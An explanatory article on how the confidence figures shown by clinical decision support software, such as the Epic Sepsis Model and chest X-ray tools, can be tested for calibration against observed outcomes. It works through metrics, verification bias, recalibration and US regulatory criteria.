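# Calibration testing of the confidence that clinical decision support and other AI systems show to their operators

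## What does a displayed confidence say?

Calibration testing compares the probabilities that software shows with how often the predicted events happen. If a hospital program gives 200 patients a 20% risk of dying within a month and about 40 of them die, the program is well calibrated at that level. If 10 die, its figures are four times too high, even if it ranked the patients perfectly by risk. Clinicians rely partly on such figures when deciding whether to treat a patient. Language models, policing software and military systems also show their users a confidence level, and in principle they can be tested the same way.

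The medical programs are called clinical decision support. AccessGUDID's *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, an entry in the US register of medical devices, describes them as software that takes in patient records or hand-entered data and returns information for care, such as a reminder, a risk score or a suggested dose, to the professional responsible for the patient. The operator is whoever reads the output or decides on the settings, which can be a clinician or the organisation that configures the software, such as a hospital or screening programme. The two have different powers over the displayed confidence.

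### The numbers on the screen

CRASH, a web calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3% (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*). The 59% is the probability of a patient outcome, so it can be checked by following many patients who received about 59% and counting how many have died or are severely disabled at six months.

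The Epic Sepsis Model displays a similar-looking number that means something different. The model runs inside the electronic health record that Epic sells to hospitals, and it warns of sepsis, the organ failure that can follow when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Version 2 computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score is not an absolute probability. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. It also reports that, by the vendor's count, 125 health care organisations used version 1 and 78 used version 2 in May 2025, so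 many clinicians see a score that is easy to misread as a percentage risk.

Scores of this type are also common in imaging. Programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays produce what WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* calls a numerical abnormality score, which users compare with a threshold they choose. The scale is not defined by how often people with a given score have tuberculosis, and its meaning can change when the maker updates the program. In a table from the Stop TB Partnership, a threshold of 50 caught 97% of tuberculosis cases with version 6 of one program and 90% with version 7.

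Other X-ray software shows a confidence in its own classification, meaning how sure the user can be that a label such as "collapsed lung" is right. The label is already true or false when the X-ray is taken, and a more accurate test, such as a CT scan, can check it. With only two possible labels, this confidence can be converted into the probability of the finding. For example, 80% confidence in "no collapsed lung" means a 20% probability of a collapsed lung, but a hurried reader may mistake the 80% for the risk. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a product's confidence is really a probability. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared one product, hChestXR, with an emergency physician. The product gives each of eight findings a confidence from 1 to 100 and marks a finding as positive above 50. The researchers had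 no access to scores of 50 or less, so they did not analyze calibration.

The label on the screen does not settle whether a number is a score or a probability. These are different quantities, but two papers on Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a widely studied product, use both terms for the same output. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* refers to a "probability or abnormality score" between 0 and 100. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* calls the figure an abnormality score and, a sentence later, a probability in per cent. A developer can turn a score into a probability by fitting it to outcomes. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) did this for the Sepsis ImmunoScore. They regressed actual sepsis outcomes on their model's raw predictions to get a figure meant as the probability of sepsis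 within 24 hours. They then divided that figure into four categories, from low to very high, so a clinician who looks only at the category does not see the probability.

Some displays show more than one value. An interval gives a range, as in CRASH. A prediction set lists possible answers, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", and is designed to include the true answer for a chosen share of patients, for example 90%. Coverage is the share of intervals or sets that contain the truth. One way to build prediction sets is conformal prediction, which uses held-back cases with known answers to set how long the lists must be. A long list signals doubt, so the display need not include a percentage.

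### Calibration and discrimination

A stated probability p is calibrated when

P(event | stated p) = p

A displayed confidence is calibrated if, among all the patients who receive the figure p, a share p have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of a 10% risk, where 10 in 100 such patients should have or develop the condition. Because the definition applies to groups, a single patient can neither confirm nor refute a 10% risk. How large the groups must be and how to measure miscalibration are questions of test method.

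Discrimination is a different property, and researchers report it far more often. It is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher number than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

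The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, demonstrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women from a later study, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a woman at 90% would drop to 0.9%, and no surgeon who went by the figures would offer anybody advanced cancer surgery. Conversely, a model that gave every woman 49% would be calibrated, because 49% of the tumours in this group were malignant, but it would be of no use in telling one woman from another.

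A gap between stated and observed risk can change how many people are treated. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a stated risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would have selected 206. A health service that chose by AUROC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men as it would have with QRISK2.

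An abnormality score is not a predicted frequency, so strictly speaking it cannot fail a calibration test. One can still divide the score by 100 and test the result as if it were a probability, as Dutta and colleagues did with the Epic score. This tests how accurate the score is when read as a percentage, a reading they warn against.

### Two kinds of interval

One kind of displayed confidence is an interval around a measurable quantity, such as gestational age, the age of a pregnancy. Several companies now offer ultrasound software that estimates it. UNC School of Medicine announced one such tool in *UNC innovation in AI enabled ultrasound receives FDA clearance* (2026). The tool works from simple sweeps of the probe and needs no expert to take or read the images. The model in *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, by Benson, Walton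 and colleagues (2025), gives an estimate with an uncertainty value that depends on image quality. In a validation on 742 fetuses, its mean absolute error was 1.7 days at 14 to 18 weeks and 2.8 days at 18 to 24 weeks.

Suppose a screen shows a gestational age of 20 weeks and 3 days, give or take 5 days, as a 95% interval. The interval either contains the pregnancy's true age or misses it. Over 1,000 pregnancies, about 950 intervals should contain the true age. Even a model with a small average error can fall short of this if its intervals are too narrow. In practice the true age is itself an estimate. Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, had two sonographers measure each fetus from crown to rump without seeing each other's results, then used a statistical model to allow for measurement error. The intervals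 can still be checked, but the check is only as good as the estimate of the true age.

A single patient's outcome cannot show whether an interval around a risk was right or wrong. Suppose the screen shows "20% (12 to 31%)" for the risk of a stroke. The patient either has a stroke or does not, so the outcome, written as a probability, is 1 or 0. Both values fall outside the interval from 0.12 to 0.31, whether the interval is right or wrong.

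The interval usually shows how much the estimate depends on the sample of patients used to develop the model. If the developers had drawn another sample of the same size from the same population, they would have got a somewhat different model and a different estimate for this patient. Riley and colleagues illustrate this with two models for the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed with the same method but using data from 40,830 patients for one and 500 for the other. They refitted each model 10,000 times on resampled data to get a spread of estimates for each of five individuals. For one of these individuals, the model based on 500 patients gave a risk of 24% with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to guide a decision.

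A narrow interval is weaker evidence than it looks. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, argue that an individual has no single true risk, because a risk is a frequency in a group of people who share certain characteristics. Everyone belongs to countless such groups, and choosing different characteristics gives a different risk, which philosophers call the reference class problem. To measure the effect of this and other choices, the researchers trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying the modelling technique, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. When only the sample varied, the central 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the technique,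 measurement and hospital varied too, the span was still 39 points with 10,000. Malignancy was common in these data, which widens such spans, and the larger training sets were synthetic. Even so, the usual interval would have shown only the 4-point span, and the average AUROC stayed above 0.9 throughout.

One kind of interval around a risk can be tested against outcomes, because it describes a group of patients. In a breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, patients with a stated five-year recurrence risk of 80% had an interval of 78% to 100% around their observed frequency of recurrence. A doctor can say that of 100 people with the same stated risk, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence within five years, and a later study can count how many do.

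### The decision threshold and its price

Most clinical decisions are yes or no, so using a probability to make one requires a decision threshold, which is the stated probability or score at or above which the operator acts. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* reports that British guidelines have recommended a statin for people whose ten-year cardiovascular risk is 10% or more.

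A threshold implies a view about costs, and the arithmetic is short. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. At the threshold t the two sides are equal, which gives

t / (1 − t) = H / B

With the threshold t at 10%, the ratio is 1 to 9. Someone who treats at this threshold counts the benefit of one correct treatment as nine times the harm of one needless treatment, and accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive. In the ADNEX case, this means advanced surgery on up to nine women with benign tumours for each woman with a malignant one. The rate is nine to one among women exactly at the threshold, but lower overall because the other women treated have higher risks.

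Using a 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false positives per true positive, while using a 40% threshold means accepting up to 1.5. Clinicians from different countries who discussed ADNEX proposed thresholds across that whole range. The 2024 paper by Van Calster and colleagues treats such disagreement as legitimate, because the weight of each consequence may vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system. A statistical formula therefore cannot determine the right threshold.

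A displayed score can be read as odds only if it is a calibrated probability. Epic recommended a score of 25 as the threshold for first evaluations of its sepsis model. If 25 meant a 25% chance of sepsis, there would be at most three false alerts for each true one. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for each true one at the three hospitals they studied when they counted by hospital stay, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately.

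The decision threshold also determines whether a wide interval matters. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* uses the 10% threshold for statins as an example. An interval from 30% to 95% is very wide, but every value in it favours treatment, so its width does not affect the decision. An interval from 5% to 30% leaves the decision open because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

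In tuberculosis screening, "calibration" can mean choosing a threshold score for a local programme, which is how the Stop TB Partnership uses the word. A programme can calibrate its threshold in this sense without anyone comparing stated probabilities with outcomes.

### What the operator can change

An operator may be able to move the threshold, change the level of an interval, or give the number more or less weight in the decision.

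The organisation often sets the threshold. Each health system picks the Epic score that triggers an alert, and the bedside clinician sees only whether there is an alert. Tuberculosis programmes choose their thresholds with laboratory workload in mind. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* cites a Nigerian study in which lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 increased the number of molecular tests from 435 to 738. The hospital that used hChestXR kept the manufacturer's cut-off. Where the screen shows a plain percentage, as with CRASH, the clinician and the patient can each apply a personal threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk were 5% or more.

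The level of an interval is the share of cases in which it should contain the true value. CRASH prints 95% intervals. A 50% interval from the same model would be much narrower and look more precise, though it would be based on the same information. Whoever configures the display chooses the level, unless the screen lets the clinician choose it.

Weight is the least visible of these settings. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, its order (FDA (2024)) required clinicians to use the score together with laboratory findings and their own assessment, and never as the sole basis for a judgement about sepsis. The order gives no formula for combining them, so clinicians decide how much weight to give the score for each patient, and they usually leave no record of it. Organisations also change the weight. Many hospital systems let staff mute sepsis alerts for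 some hours, and any new alert during that time gets no weight.

Reweighting in this sense does not change the displayed number. Epic's customers can also have the sepsis model's predictors reweighted to suit their own patients, which does change the number and in effect gives the hospital a new model to test.

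## How is calibration tested against observed outcomes?

To test a displayed probability, a hospital needs patients whose data were not used to build the model, the probability the model gave each of them, and a record of which of them later had the predicted event. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into five steps: obtain suitable data, compute the predictions, compare them with the outcomes, assess whether they would help decisions, and report the results. A poor choice in either of the first two steps can make the comparison unreliable.

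### Before the comparison

Testers first choose an outcome and time window that match the displayed prediction. If the display shows the risk of death within 30 days, for example, they need to count all deaths in that period, including those after discharge. Whoever records the outcome should not know the model's inputs. A cardiologist who knows that the patient is an elderly smoker with chest pain may read a borderline narrowing as disease, which makes a model that uses the same facts look better than it is. If the software keeps updating its prediction, as the Epic Sepsis Model does, testers must also decide which of a patient's scores to compare with the outcome.

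Some patients leave a study before the window closes, which statisticians call censoring. If a woman moves away two years into a five-year window, nobody knows whether her cancer had come back by year five. Counting her as free of recurrence would lower the observed frequency of recurrence. Survival methods such as the Kaplan-Meier estimate avoid this by counting her only for the two years she was followed.

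The testers then apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting anything, because a refitted model is a different model. They also have to freeze settings that look like technical details, because a test result holds only for the settings used. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested the pretrained neural network TabICLv2 on simulated patients with known true risks. TabICLv2 has a built-in setting called the temperature, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme. With a 10% event rate and 3,000 patients to learn from, 8% to 13% of trials met Ebrahim's criteria for weak calibration at the default temperature of 0.9, compared with 62% to 71% at 1.0.

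A model should be tested on new patients who resemble those clinicians will use it on. UK Biobank, a large research database, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so Riley and colleagues warn that a test on its data leaves a model's accuracy uncertain for younger and older people. The model's inputs must also be available when clinicians use it. A model used before surgery to predict death afterwards cannot rely on measurements taken during the operation.

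Calibration has to be tested on patients who were not in the development data, even if they come from the same population, because a model also learns chance patterns in that data. In Ebrahim's simulation, a form of logistic regression designed to avoid extreme estimates still missed the criteria in about a quarter of trials when it was trained on 3,000 patients with a 10% event rate.

### Four levels of calibration

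Take an invented cohort of 1,000 patients, each of whom received one of three stated risks.

| Stated risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 25 | 5% |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 45 | 15% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 15% |

The model ranks these patients reasonably well. Those with a higher stated risk had the event more often, and the AUROC is 0.75. But every stated probability is twice the correct value, and the AUROC would be the same if the probabilities were the correct 5%, 15% and 40%.

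Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, which are, from the least to the most demanding, mean, weak, moderate and strong. Mean calibration compares totals:

O:E ratio = observed events / sum of the stated probabilities

The ratio of observed to expected events in the cohort is 150 / 300 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimates risk. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.58, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overestimate.

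The calibration intercept also measures the general level, but on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. To find the intercept, the testers fit a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a single unknown, a:

log-odds of the event = a + log-odds of p

The calibration intercept, a, should be 0, and a negative value means the system overestimates risk. In the cohort, a is −1.30, so the best single correction is to multiply the odds of every stated risk by e^(−1.30), or about 0.27.

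Weak calibration requires in addition that the stated risks have the right spread. The testers add a second unknown, b, the calibration slope:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of p

The target for the slope b is 1. In the cohort, the stated risks of 10% and 80% are 3.58 apart in log-odds, while the observed frequencies of 5% and 40% are only 2.54 apart. The fitted slope, which also uses the patients at 30%, is 0.68. A slope below 1 usually means that high stated risks are too high and low ones too low. Here the low ones are also too high, because the general overestimation outweighs the error in spread.

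A calibration test should check both the level and the spread of a model's predictions, because a model can get one right and the other wrong. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its O:E ratio was almost perfect at 1.01, but its slope was 0.72. Another of their models, for the recurrence of breast cancer within five years, had a slope of 1.10, with a confidence interval that included 1, but an O:E ratio of 1.27. The ADNEX ovarian model also had about the right spread (slope 0.93) but the wrong level (O:E 1.23).

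Moderate calibration is calibration in the ordinary sense, meaning that the observed frequency matches the stated risk at every level of risk. The cohort has only three stated risks, so a table is enough to check it. Real models produce thousands of values, often one per patient, so testers estimate a smooth calibration curve, using a flexible regression of the outcome on the stated risk, and plot it against the diagonal. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee that the curve follows the diagonal, because they describe only a straight line on the log-odds scale.

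Many studies divide patients into ten equal groups and plot each group's averages instead of a curve. In the heart attack example, nine of the ten groups had stated risks below 20%, and the top group averaged about 40%. The plotted points therefore stopped at about 40% and missed the higher stated risks, where the curve showed the largest errors. Riley and colleagues add that researchers can manipulate a grouped plot by changing the number of groups.

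The expected calibration error (ECE), common in machine learning, condenses a grouped plot into one number. For each group g, with n_g of the n patients:

ECE = sum over groups of (n_g / n) × |observed frequency − average stated risk|

For the cohort this gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.15, an average error of 15 percentage points. Errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose half the patients in a group are shown 10% and half are shown 30%, and 20% of each half have the event. The ECE for that group is zero, although every figure shown is wrong by 10 points.

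The ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. If 1,000 patients all have a true and stated risk of 15% and the testers split them at random into ten groups, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03. With 10,000 patients, it is about 0.01. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the smooth curve and each patient's stated risk. It requires no groups, but its value depends on how the curve is smoothed. The ICI was 0.017 for the heart attack model and 0.109 for the breast cancer model.

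Strong calibration means that the stated risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics. Suppose a corrected model shows a 40% risk for 200 patients, and 80 of them have the event. If 60 of those events occur among 100 men and 20 among 100 women, the model is moderately calibrated at 40%, but its figure is too low for men and too high for women. With many characteristics, most combinations occur in few patients or none, so nobody can check them all. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) reports that the researchers who proposed the four levels consider strong calibration unachievable and not strictly desirable, and recommend aiming for moderate calibration. Testers can still partly test strong calibration by drawing separate curves for important subgroups.

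The Brier score does not belong to any one level, because it mixes calibration with discrimination:

Brier score = average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The predictions for this cohort score 0.15, which equals the ECE only because every observed frequency in this example is half the stated risk. A model that gave every patient the overall rate of 15% would score 0.1275, so the inflated probabilities score worse than a model that does not distinguish between patients. With the same ranking and the correct probabilities, the score would be 0.11. Van Calster and colleagues consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same patients but hard to interpret by itself.

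### A failed test in Innsbruck

Edlinger, Wanitschek and colleagues (2017), in *External validation and extension of a diagnostic model*, tested a model that estimates the probability of obstructive coronary artery disease, a narrowing of at least one main heart artery by half or more. Their 4,888 patients had come to a clinic in Innsbruck for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of these arteries using a catheter, so all of them had a definitive result. Of these patients, 44% had the disease.

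The AUROC was 0.69, down from 0.79 when the model was developed. The calibration intercept was −1.04 (95% interval −1.10 to −0.97), so the model overestimated risk in general, and the slope was 0.63 (0.58 to 0.69), so its estimates were also too extreme. Correcting only the general overestimation would lower a predicted risk of 60% to about 35%. Predicted risks ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, but observed frequencies ranged only from 5% to 75%, so about one in four patients with a predicted risk near 100% did not have the disease.

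Part of the explanation is that the disease was less common in Innsbruck than in the comparable hospitals in the development data, where 60% of patients had it. Chest pain was also defined differently. The developers had classified symptoms by formal criteria, such as whether exertion brought on the pain and rest relieved it, and in their data typical pain multiplied the odds of disease by 7.4. Doctors in Innsbruck had recorded chest pain more simply, as part of routine care. The model gave this loosely defined symptom the same weight as typical pain, although in Innsbruck it multiplied the odds by only 1.7.

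The researchers then refitted the model by re-estimating the weight of every predictor from the Innsbruck patients. Nearly all the weights shrank, and the highest stated risk fell to about 85%. Calibration improved, but the AUROC rose only to 0.70, and adding four blood measurements brought it to 0.72. The improved calibration curve comes from the same 4,888 patients used to estimate the new weights, so it shows that the refitted model fits those patients, but testing the model would require data from other patients.

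### P-values, pass marks and what to report

Many studies use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to decide whether a model is calibrated. It sorts patients into groups by stated risk, usually ten, compares observed with expected events in each group and combines the differences into one p-value. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it, as do Riley and colleagues. The groups are arbitrary, and the p-value gives neither the size of the error nor its direction.

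The result also depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose a system shows a 10% risk for a group of patients, and 10.5% of them have the event. With 1,000 such patients, the group adds about 0.3 to the test statistic, far below 3.8, the usual significance threshold for a single comparison. With 100,000 patients, it adds about 28. The half-point error matters equally little in both cases, but it would be statistically significant only in the larger study. In small studies, researchers may present a non-significant result as proof of good calibration.

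Ebrahim compared the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with ten others in the simulation. When the average error was one percentage point, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test detected the problem in 35% of trials. Several alternatives that use the same information detected it in 40% to 42%, and a test that also uses the patients' characteristics did so in 56%. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test's false alarm rate was close to the intended 5%. Its lack of power is modest, and a different test would not solve the larger problem that no p-value measures how wrong the probabilities are. Ebrahim recommends checking predictions with a better test, such as the Cox test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope 1. That advice is sound as long as the p-value accompanies a calibration curve rather than replacing it.

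A fixed pass mark may reject a useful model. For event rates of 10% and 30%, Ebrahim counts a model as weakly calibrated if its average stated risk is within one percentage point of the true average, its intercept is within 0.1 of 0 and its slope is within 0.1 of 1. Moderate calibration also requires an ICI of at most 0.015. The heart attack model, with a slope of 0.72, would fail. Yet Riley and colleagues argue that it might still be useful, because its largest errors are for patients with stated risks above 30%, whom doctors would treat as high-risk anyway. It is very well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where a treatment decision is more likely to depend on the figure. By the same reasoning, a model could meet a pass mark on average and still be wrong in the range of risks that matters most for treatment decisions.

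*The Lancet Digital Health* published guidance on reporting in December 2025. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) reviews 32 measures and lists four items as essential:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives
- a plot of the stated probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the event

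Only 17 of the 32 measures met both of the paper's requirements. The first is that the correct probabilities get the best score on average, and the second is that the measure either leaves out the consequences of errors or weighs them properly. Classification measures, such as the share of patients the model puts on the right side of the threshold, fail the first requirement at most clinically relevant thresholds, so a model's score can improve as its probabilities get worse.

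The guidance's essential list includes no single-number measure of calibration. In the 2024 preprint, Van Calster and colleagues explain that a plot shows when a model overestimates risk in one range and underestimates it in another, a pattern that a summary measure can hide. They accept the O:E ratio and slope without a plot only for internal validation, which uses patients from the population that supplied the development data. Riley and colleagues ask for the O:E ratio, the intercept and the slope, all with confidence intervals, in addition to the plot. A vendor that publishes only an ECE meets neither recommendation.

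### How many patients

Under an older rule of thumb, a calibration curve requires at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. For smaller studies, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope. The Innsbruck study, with 2,127 patients who had the disease and 2,761 who did not, far exceeded this minimum. The invented cohort, with 150 events, falls short of it, although its O:E ratio clearly shows that the model overestimates risk.

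Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, and propose replacing rules of thumb with a calculation for the model and setting at hand. The O:E ratio shows why. If φ is the share of patients who have the event and n is the number of patients, then for a ratio near 1

standard error of ln(O:E) ≈ √((1 − φ) / (n × φ))

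Suppose the testers want a 95% interval from about 0.91 to 1.10 around a ratio of 1. They need about 420 patients if half have the event, about 2,400 if 15% do, and about 13,700 if 3% do. The number of events needed also rises as the event becomes rarer, from about 210 to about 410, so a fixed count of 200 is roughly right for common events and too low for rare ones.

The slope and the curve need separate calculations. The slope is hard to estimate if nearly all patients have similar stated risks, even in a large sample. The curve can be precise at low stated risks and almost uninformative at high ones, where there may be few patients. Even in the invented cohort, the observed rate of 40% among the 200 patients with a stated risk of 80% has a 95% interval of about 33% to 47%.

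### When only flagged patients have outcomes

Doctors often order the definitive test only if the software states a high risk, so outcomes are missing for patients with a low stated risk. Suppose the hospital in the example tests only patients with a stated risk of 30% or more. It finds 125 of the 150 events and misses the 25 among patients with a stated risk of 10%.

If the testers exclude the untested patients, they get an O:E ratio of 125 / 250 = 0.5. This ratio is correct for the patients with high figures but gives no information about those with a figure of 10%, among whom the dangerous misses would occur.

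Counting untested patients as healthy can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. For example, a model correctly estimates patients' risks at 5%, 15% or 40% and flags those at 15% or above for testing. It predicts 150 events, but the hospital records only 125 because it misses those among untested patients. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is then 0.83, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The same error can also make a model that gives sick patients very low risk estimates appear correct.

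Using whatever test results exist for unflagged patients can be worse. Suppose doctors choose 50 of the 500 patients given a 10% risk to test because they look ill, and 15 of them have the disease. The observed frequency is 30%, so the model appears to underestimate risk threefold, even though it overestimates risk twofold across all 500 patients.

This problem, known as verification bias, can arise even when every patient in the data has had the test. All 4,888 patients in the Innsbruck data had angiography, but only because someone had referred them. Edlinger and colleagues acknowledge that some low-risk patients never reached the clinic. They expect the effect to be small because their hospital also serves ordinary local patients, but they could not measure it.

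A less invasive test can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Real-World Validation of the AI-Enabled Vectorcardiographic CSG-Index for Obstructive Coronary Artery Disease* describes a 224-patient study of an index computed from the heart's electrical signals. Patients without invasive angiography entered the wider analysis only as negatives, and only if a CT scan had shown no narrowing of 50% or more. All 21 patients whose scans showed such a narrowing went on to have angiography. This is much safer than assuming that untested patients are healthy, but a patient whose obstruction the CT scan missed still counts as a correct negative.

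The more general remedy is to give the definitive test to a random sample of the unflagged patients. If the hospital tests 100 of the 500 patients whose displayed risk was 10% and finds 5 events, each tested patient represents five, so the estimate for the group is 25 events. Testing only a sample makes the estimate less precise. Finding 5 events in 100 patients is compatible with a true frequency from about 2% to 11%, which does not quite rule out the stated 10%. If the test is risky, as angiography is to a small degree, the hospital must also justify performing it on people who probably do not need it.

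### Testing the coverage of intervals

Testers check intervals around a measurable quantity, such as gestational age, by counting how many contain the true value. If 910 of 1,000 intervals labelled 95% contain it, coverage is 91%, with a confidence interval of about 89% to 93%, which excludes 95%. The labelled intervals are therefore too narrow. If 91 of 100 contained it, the confidence interval would be about 84% to 96%, and testers could not rule out coverage of 95%.

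Testers should report the average width of the intervals as well as their coverage, because an interval can be too wide to be useful. One from 0 to 42 weeks, for example, contains the true age of nearly every pregnancy. Testers should also count the misses on each side. If 85 of the 90 misses are pregnancies older than the upper limit, the software underestimates age, and wider intervals would reduce the misses without correcting the underestimate. Software that offers several levels needs a separate count for each one, because good coverage at 95% does not guarantee that the 50% interval contains half of the true values. Coverage can also be good on average but poor in a subgroup.

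The test of prediction sets is the same count, with the average length of the list in place of the width.

Nobody can observe a real patient's true risk, so researchers cannot count how many patients' risk intervals contain the true value. They can do this in a simulation like Ebrahim's, where the true risks are known, but the result applies to the simulated population. With real patients, the closest substitute is the confidence band around the calibration curve.

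### Recalibration

If a model fails, the hospital can often correct its probabilities without replacing it. The mildest correction changes only the intercept. Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers know as Platt scaling, changes the intercept and the slope. For the invented cohort, the results are:

| Observed frequency | As displayed | New intercept | New intercept and slope |
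|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 15% | 30% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| 40% | 80% | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.048 | 0.011 |

Changing the intercept alone lowers the expected number of events to 150, so the O:E ratio becomes 1, but the highest figure is still too high and the other two are now too low. Changing the slope as well keeps the ratio at 1 and removes most of the remaining error. Both corrections preserve the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays at 0.75.

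Isotonic regression is more flexible because it replaces the straight line on the log-odds scale with any curve that never falls as the stated risk rises. A full refit, as in Innsbruck, re-estimates the weight of every predictor and can change how patients rank by risk. The hospital can also add new predictors. *A clinical prediction rule for the diagnosis of coronary artery disease* describes how researchers tested the Diamond-Forrester model, an older model for coronary disease, on patients from 14 hospitals, then updated and extended it.

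A more thorough correction needs more data because it has more to estimate. In one of Ebrahim's simulated settings, logistic recalibration on 100 local patients raised the average error of a neural network called TabPFN-3.5 from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With 500 patients, it left the error of such models about the same or slightly lower, and it helped greatly where the original model was poor. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 patients. Recalibration on 500 patients also did some harm where the model was trained on 3,000 patients from the same population, because it replaced a good estimate with a noisier one.

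Recalibration helped most when the event rate had changed. Using data from the International Stroke Trial, Ebrahim took models developed in a population where 80% of patients died or became dependent and applied them to one where 55% did. The average error was 20 to 22 percentage points. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced it to between 1.4 and 2.3 points.

The hospital then has to test the corrected model on patients it did not use for the correction. The correction sets the O:E ratio and the slope to 1 on the patients it was fitted to, even if it won't work for others. Passing a significance test is also weak evidence that the corrected model is well calibrated. Ebrahim tried a rule that recalibrated a model if it failed the Cox test, then applied another test and flagged the model if it failed again. Only about half of the recalibrated models without a flag were adequately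 calibrated.

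## Who has to test calibration before clinicians see the number?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that a displayed probability must pass a calibration test before clinicians see it. Both have rules about accuracy, documentation and what makers must tell users, but a maker can meet much of what these rules require without comparing any stated risk with an observed frequency. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand a review before sale only if the software legally counts as a medical device.

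### Which risk scores the FDA reviews

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains how it reads the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
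2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

Programs that analyze chest X-rays fail the first criterion, so they remain devices regardless of the confidence number they show. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion.

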